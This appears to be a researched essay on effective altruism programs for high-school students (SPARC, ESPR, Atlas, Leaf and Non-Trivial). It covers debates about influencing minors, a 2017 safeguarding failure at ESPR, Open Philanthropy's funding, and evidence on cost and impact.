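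Beliefs about AI can change a young person's plans even without an outreach program. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* reports that a student left MIT because she worried she might not live to graduate. She now works at an AI safety nonprofit, so it is hard to call her leaving simply a harm. But anyone who teaches 16-year-olds about AI risk should expect some of them to take it just as seriously, and should decide beforehand what to tell them about finishing school.

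### Impressionability, parents and the word "convert"

Nanda found outreach to high schoolers more ethically questionable than outreach to university students because he thought high schoolers were significantly more impressionable, especially around people they respected. He admitted that this was partly true of university students too, and that his line was arbitrary.

Another commenter replied that teenagers will be influenced by other ideas anyway, so the movement might as well make a careful effort to share its own. One of the people in the group chat similarly said that morally serious teenagers will find climate activism or socialism if they don't find EA. Nanda answered that the amount of influence matters, and that most teenagers never encounter the kind of strong, deliberate influence Shlegeris had in mind. A commenter named Linch added that EA's values are more "totalizing" than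 most alternatives.

Nanda and Linch have the stronger argument, at least for a residential camp, where a teenager spends days surrounded by interesting adults. The reply is much more convincing for a talk at school, but the short talks, which raise the fewest worries about consent, didn't work.

Some commenters objected to Shlegeris's statement that younger people might be easier to "convert". Darius Meissner advised against the word because it could make people uncomfortable and damage the movement's reputation. Shlegeris said it was concise and standard marketing terminology. Ryan Carey replied that in marketing it means getting someone to take a specific action, such as buying a product, and that without a specified action it sounds like religious conversion. Another commenter thought the word especially dangerous to use about high schoolers, given how many cults and near-cults had arisen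 in communities close to EA.

One later reply to the post disagreed, worrying that policing words would make people hesitant to do outreach at all. Todd objected to more than the wording. He said he tried to give people information that would help them make better decisions by their own standards. A program that worked this way would have to treat a student who listened carefully and said no as a good result, which is difficult if its funders are counting recruits.

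Shlegeris wrote only one line about the politics of working with minors, saying it was more delicate than outreach to older people. A commenter, tamgent, thought he had left out the parents. A teenager might give away their pocket money, move to another country or drop a career plan that their parents cared about, and angry parents could complain publicly and make things harder for the next project. Parents of young adults may be just as unhappy but have less standing to object. Tamgent didn't think this ruled outreach out, and knew a teacher whose EA club at a specialist maths school for 16- to 18-year-olds in the UK seemed to be going quite well.

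SHIC's staff were surprised to meet very little controversy when they taught EA ideas in classrooms. But their sessions were mostly short and took place in schools that had invited them. Parents who don't mind an 80-minute lesson on charities may feel differently about a summer camp that changes what their child wants to do in life.

### The safeguarding failure at ESPR

Shlegeris's last point was that there would be a risk of abuse if more organisations did this work in person. In the highest-rated comment under the post, Matthew van der Merwe said this risk deserved more than a brief mention, because such work had already gone wrong at one of the two programs Shlegeris held up as examples.

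CFAR, which helped run ESPR, said in a 2019 statement that it had let a man assist at the 2017 camp even though many of its staff found him sometimes manipulative and often dismissive of ordinary ethical norms. According to the statement, he invited a student, who was a minor, to leave the camp early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert, after persuading a CFAR employee to ask the camp director for permission. Several other staff members stepped in to stop it, and by then the student had decided not to go.

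In 2018 people publicly accused the man of abusing former partners. CFAR considered the accusations credible and told ESPR's students and their parents. It said it hadn't known of any accusations when it let him work at the camp. Neither CFAR nor the student he invited believed that any student had been harmed, but CFAR still called the invitation "a clear violation of common sense ethics" and the decision to let him help "particularly unwise".

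CFAR's later response was also inadequate, by its own account. It stopped inviting him to youth programs but didn't ban him from its other events. In January 2018 a former partner took allegations of abuse to a panel that CFAR had set up to decide who could attend. The panel recommended against a ban in a report that didn't mention the abuse allegations, and CFAR's leaders accepted the recommendation. They later thought they should have noticed that something was wrong, because much of the report read like a press release for him. They disbanded the panel after the accusations became public.

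CFAR blamed itself for spending a lot of time on its curriculum and very little on vetting volunteers and guests. It also thought it had undervalued procedures that work even when someone is manipulating the staff. It promised to be more cautious about invitations and made it easier for staff to veto them.

Colleagues did intervene, and that deserves some credit. But the man should never have been there, and a camp can't rely on the right people happening to hear about a bad idea in time. Van der Merwe called it a terrible track record, and a strong reason not to do more of this work without a high degree of assurance that people had learned the right lessons. That condition is demanding but possible to meet, since schools look after teenagers every day. Carey suggested in 2021 that a few people with teaching experience could improve the quality of the summer programs.

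The same year, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the EA community, asked anyone running or planning a program for high schoolers to get in touch. CEA (2021) offered advice and introductions to other organisers to those who filled in a one-minute form in *Running an EA outreach project involving high school students?* The contact was Catherine Low, who had managed SHIC. CEA thought school outreach might be very promising. It thought the extra risks were worth tracking and reducing, but would not normally justify significantly changing, delaying or scaling down a project.

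That is a much more relaxed position than that of van der Merwe, who wanted the assurance first. The form was also voluntary, and CEA later added a note that it might have less capacity to advise over time, so the students' safety still depended mostly on whoever ran the camp.

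## What Open Philanthropy funded, and what became of the programs

In 2021, Open Philanthropy published a call for proposals, written by Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel, for camps, scholarships, workshops and similar programs for promising people aged 15 to 25. They had in mind people unusually gifted at things like science, philosophy or debating, and they wanted participants to meet people already working to improve the long-term future. Their examples of programs that did this included SPARC and ESPR.

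Bergal and Zabel reasoned much as Shlegeris had, and could now also cite the 2020 survey. Of the answers to a question about how to interest people similar to the respondents, 10% suggested starting outreach younger, particularly in high school.

They also called this "a sensitive area" and warned that such programs could do harm by giving young people negative experiences. They encouraged applicants to hire staff who could discuss new ideas with young people while respecting their intellectual autonomy, and pointed them to CEA for advice. But they didn't make any of this a condition of applying, which seems too lax after what happened at ESPR.

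In the call, Bergal and Zabel were especially interested in programs that could reach hundreds to tens of thousands of people a year. They were open to annual budgets in the millions of dollars, though they expected newcomers to start with a small pilot. One of their hypothetical examples was a free two-week summer school in Oxford for high schoolers with Olympiad results or high test scores. Another offered undergraduates a week in Berkeley and a $20,000 scholarship. They noted that the scholarship might attract people who only wanted the money, and suggested using essays and interviews to find applicants with a real interest.

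In her March 2022 update, Claire Zabel wrote that she expected to do more with high schoolers, for the reasons in Shlegeris's post. The update also helps explain why her team was willing to spend so much. The team had committed about $17 million in 2019 and $60 million in 2021, and had already passed $65 million for 2022. Zabel now thought the time of committed longtermists was scarcer than money, so it often made sense to spend more to save them work. She regretted not having pushed harder for promising bets with little evidence behind them, but she also worried that her team would be drawn to projects that spent a lot and produced impressive-sounding numbers.

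By August 2022 the call had brought in 94 applications, about 24 of which seemed unrelated to EA or longtermism. Open Philanthropy had funded 25 of the others, giving out more than $5 million. The projects included the Apollo Fellowship, a summer program that introduced young competitive debaters to topics such as AI and existential risk, and an essay contest about Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* for students of high-school age and up. Open Philanthropy said it had enough money to fund more good applications than it received.

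### What SPARC's and ESPR's results can tell us

SPARC is a two-week summer program that teaches quantitative and practical reasoning. Bergal and Zabel suggested that a workshop on probability, rough estimation, betting and cognitive biases would overlap heavily with SPARC's curriculum. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $700,000 over two years for SPARC, according to *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* (2022), a page from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy hoped SPARC would encourage students to work on projects related to EA and longtermism. It also recommended a separate grant of $180,000.

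The claims about the camps' results under Buck Shlegeris's post sound contradictory because people measured different things. Shlegeris mentioned alumni who were doing priority work, but not how many alumni there were in total. Ryan Carey suggested a conversion rate below 1%, but he counted only the full-time EA workers he knew of, so a 19-year-old still at university counted as a failure. He recognised part of this problem and asked for American data, since SPARC had been running for about eight years.

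The one-in-three figure is the share of participants whose career path seemed exciting, which is a much easier test to pass than having a full-time EA job. A camp with 150 alumni could have 50 on exciting career paths and one in a full-time EA job, and both commenters would be right. The commenter who gave the higher figure also thought a few outliers usually account for most of such a program's impact. If so, neither percentage is very useful.

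The camps may not have been trying to produce EA careers. Jan Kulveit wrote that ESPR had changed since 2016 and was not aiming for a high rate of conversion to EA. If so, a low rate would disappoint a funder who wanted longtermists, but the camp would not necessarily have failed by its own standards.

We can't tell from these figures what effect the camps had, because none of them includes a comparison group and many teenagers this able would have impressive careers anyway.

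### The Atlas Fellowship

The most expensive attempt to act on the argument was the Atlas Fellowship. When it launched in April 2022, it offered about 100 high-school students from anywhere in the world a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer program. Open Philanthropy had recommended $5 million for it in March. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave another $5 million, according to the EA Forum's page on the fellowship.

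FTX collapsed that November. Open Philanthropy recommended a further $1.8 million in December and another $2 million in April 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026), which draws on the funder's database. That brought Open Philanthropy's total to $8.8 million, more than twelve times its 2022 grant to SPARC.

In its first summer, Atlas ran five 11-day programs in Berkeley and near Oxford for 111 students. (Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, a profile of the nonprofit, gives the number as 106.) Core classes covered subjects such as reasoning, markets and mathematical modelling, and students could choose sessions on topics like AI risk, game theory or ending poverty. Applicants had to solve puzzles and answer odd questions, such as whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy our food or our music.

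Students gave the program an average rating of 9 out of 10 in the Atlas Fellowship's anonymous surveys, both right afterwards and several months later. More than 80% of them responded. The median student reported using reasoning techniques about once a week, compared with once a month before the program. One organiser's subjective impression was that it had been fairly transformative for about 30% of students. Some had learned much more maths, programming or AI safety than they otherwise would have, and others had made close friends or felt that adults were taking their arguments seriously for the first time.

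These are good signs for a summer camp but weak evidence for a program that cost this much. Atlas said it selected for intelligence, rationality and initiative, not shared values, and didn't design the program to change career plans. This partly addresses the worry about pressuring teenagers. It also makes the program harder to judge by Open Philanthropy's stated purpose for the grant, which was to help talented students pursue highly impactful careers.

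In early 2023 a critic on the Forum, who had attended SPARC but been rejected by Atlas, asked why high schoolers needed $50,000 each. The critic put the total cost at $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow, including instructors and venues. Dividing the initial $10 million by the 111 students gives about $90,000. SPARC and ESPR already attracted very able teenagers without paying them, and the critic suspected that half the money would have attracted 80 to 90% of the same applicants.

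Defenders replied that Atlas was a talent search, and that if a few people have most of the impact, it can be worth paying a lot to attract one exceptional student instead of several very good ones. On this view, giving money to rich students makes sense because they are the hardest to attract with a small award. This could be true, but only if the extra money attracted better applicants, and nobody in the discussion had evidence that it did. Another commenter thought $50,000 would put off the right people, or at least fail to filter for those willing to work hard for little reward.

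The fellows were more persuasive about what the money could do for them. Most large scholarships pay only for tuition, but theirs could also pay for tutors, research and travel. One fellow could afford college but wanted to spend a year working abroad, perhaps unpaid, which the scholarship would make possible. Another might have to turn down a place at Cambridge because of the cost. One of the founders polled the fellows, and 50 to 60 answered. Seven said their parents were already paying for everything, nine had full scholarships, and 36 said a full scholarship would help their career or reduce their loans. Someone objected that students had an incentive to say yes because more money might follow.

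Many of the Atlas fellows probably benefited, although one said that most had barely touched their scholarship money in the first year. But the program could help students without helping to solve the problems the funders cared about. For its second year, Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000 and kept the 11-day program free.

Atlas closed in November 2023. Its co-founder Jonas Vollmer explained why in the Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023). He had hoped to expand to hundreds of students a year, but funders were no longer likely to support that. The program had helped talented young people take on ambitious projects, though less than he had initially hoped. He and other staff also thought they would have more impact by working on AI safety themselves.

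Vollmer's admission that the results fell short is stronger evidence than an outsider's criticism, since he knew the students and had reasons to be generous. His plan to work on AI safety directly is also consistent with the objection about delay. But he didn't say outreach to teenagers doesn't work, and a cheaper program could be worth running even if its effects were smaller.

### Leaf tries a comparison group

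Leaf, which began in Britain in 2021, tested expensive and cheap programs. *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*, by its managing director, Harris (2024), describes three residential courses and several online ones, mostly for students aged 16 and 17. For the 2021 pilot, the previous team contacted about 200 schools, got about 70 applications, and accepted 16 students, all of whom came. The students were brighter and more engaged than Harris had expected.

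In the short run, the 2022 course went about as well as he had predicted. Students seemed to change their views on which problems mattered most, but their longer-term engagement was disappointing. There was also some anecdotal evidence that the ideas had overwhelmed students, one of the risks people had warned about.

In 2023 Harris and the researcher Michael Noetel compared students who had attended that summer's residential course, the Changemakers Fellowship, with applicants who had narrowly missed a place, adjusting statistically for differences between the groups. Nobody in the debates above had done this for SPARC or Atlas. After three months they found some evidence of positive changes, but less than Harris thought would justify the cost. He guessed that the course had been about a third as cost-effective as the previous year's, even though Leaf had more experience and 755 applicants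 to choose from. He stopped prioritising residential programs.

This is better evidence than a satisfaction score, and it should lower expectations for other residential programs. But three months is too short to judge effects on careers, and one British course isn't enough to determine the value of SPARC. Harris also came to think that some of the most promising students on the course had already taken Leaf's online courses or another online program, Non-Trivial, and had got comparable value from those.

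The online courses looked better to Harris. A round in early 2024 drew 1,563 applications, helped by a former student's TikTok video with 100,000 views. The round cost about £30,000, or £250 for each student who finished at the most intensive level. Most of those students said their career plans had changed. Harris was probably right to switch, because the online courses were much cheaper. But he judged the residential course against a comparison group and the online courses largely by students' self-reports, so the apparent difference in their effects may come partly from how he measured them.

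### The money goes away, for other reasons

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It didn't name them, but Non-Trivial attributed an unexpected shortfall to "Good Ventures' exit from high school programs" in *2024 review, 2025 plans, and funding gap for Non-Trivial*. In the Forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, Leaf's head reported that Open Philanthropy no longer made community-building grants focused on high-school students or minors.

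Good Ventures said its decision, which came soon after Atlas closed, did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Non-Trivial's lead grantmaker at Open Philanthropy still wanted someone to fund the program. The grantmaker called the search for talented high schoolers "a pretty neglected niche" and said Non-Trivial met Open Philanthropy's cost-effectiveness bar for this kind of outreach.

Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Good Ventures, discussed the cuts in comments on Open Philanthropy's *An update from Good Ventures*. He said that each area took some of his limited energy as well as money, and that this was harder to justify where he lacked conviction. He was talking about the cuts in general, so we don't know how much this applied to schools. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open to funding some areas again, including work on the moral status of digital minds, but Open Philanthropy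 did not name high-school programs among them.

### Leaf and Non-Trivial in 2026

Leaf and Non-Trivial both survived. Carina Initiatives now provides multi-year funding, parents pay part of Leaf's costs, and Non-Trivial operates under Leaf's American nonprofit, though the two still run separate programs. In *Help us find and support the world’s most talented*, their staff reported that 684 students had completed Leaf's selective courses in 2026 and 125 had completed Non-Trivial's fellowship. They planned to reach 1,600 students in their main programs over the following year.

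Leaf's five-week courses take about five hours a week. Students work through the material on their own, join weekly discussion calls and do a project. In winter 2026, Leaf selected about 11% of 3,901 applicants using puzzles and questions about altruism and honesty. About 40% of the students paid nothing, but fees from the other families more than covered the direct cost of the courses.

Non-Trivial, which Peter McIntyre founded after working at 80,000 Hours, helps teenagers do a research project on a problem they choose. Applicants first take a shorter training program, and a smaller number go on to a summer fellowship with mentors. Non-Trivial charges no fees. Leaf and Non-Trivial's *2026 impact opportunities for pre-college students* advertised project grants of $1,000 and scholarships of $10,000. Only winners receive the scholarships, and their awards totaled $42,000 in 2026.

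| Program | Format | Students | Approximate cost per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, 2022 | 11 days in person, plus a $50,000 scholarship | 111 | $80,000–90,000 |
| Non-Trivial, 2026 | Online training and research | 542 completions | $550 |
| Leaf, winter 2026 | Five-week online course | 320 completions | $110 |

The Atlas figure is the critic's estimate. The other two are the reported costs divided by the number of completions, and the Leaf figure excludes overheads such as writing the curriculum. Even so, Atlas would have needed a far larger effect on each student to be better value.

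Non-Trivial's results also suggest that Atlas didn't need to offer everyone $50,000 to find able students. Non-Trivial received more than 10,000 applications in 2024, and the fellows who reported a score on the SAT, the American college admissions test, averaged 1558, slightly above the Harvard average. Non-Trivial says this is evidence about talent, not impact. Its impact is harder to judge because its students are 14 to 20, so most are years away from a job, and only 36% of the past participants it surveyed about impact replied.

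By 2026 the two organisations had traced what more than 500 recent alumni were doing. More than 40 had a role or fellowship at an EA or AI safety organisation, or were running a university group. If all of those people are among the 500, that is about 8%. But Leaf alone had more than 3,000 former students on its mailing list in 2025, and 40 out of 3,000 is just over 1%. Many of those students took only a light version of a course or are still at school, so neither percentage is a success rate, and the SPARC figures are hard to interpret for the same reason.

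One of Leaf's statistics is an attempt to measure what would have happened without it. After the winter 2026 courses, Leaf referred 43 students to Non-Trivial's training program, and 20 of them had not applied on their own. This shows that Leaf can find students another program would have missed, but it doesn't show that either program changes what they eventually do.

Some changes since 2020 address the worries about harm. Online courses avoid many of the risks of a residential camp, though not the risk of teaching upsetting ideas badly. In 2024 Non-Trivial reviewed whether its students were forming their own views, especially about EA. It then added more criticism of EA to the curriculum and stopped favouring particular causes when judging projects for prizes. No participant in the 2026 training program reported harm from the content or from other people, in feedback or through an anonymous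 form.

AI is prominent in these programs but doesn't dominate them. Many of the alumni successes the programs list are in AI safety research or policy, and one of Leaf's four courses is about the dangers of AI. The other three approach doing good through maths, biology and history. Non-Trivial's students have worked on forecasting dengue fever and detecting plant diseases. When Leaf offered its maths and AI courses side by side in early 2024, the maths course got five times as many applications.
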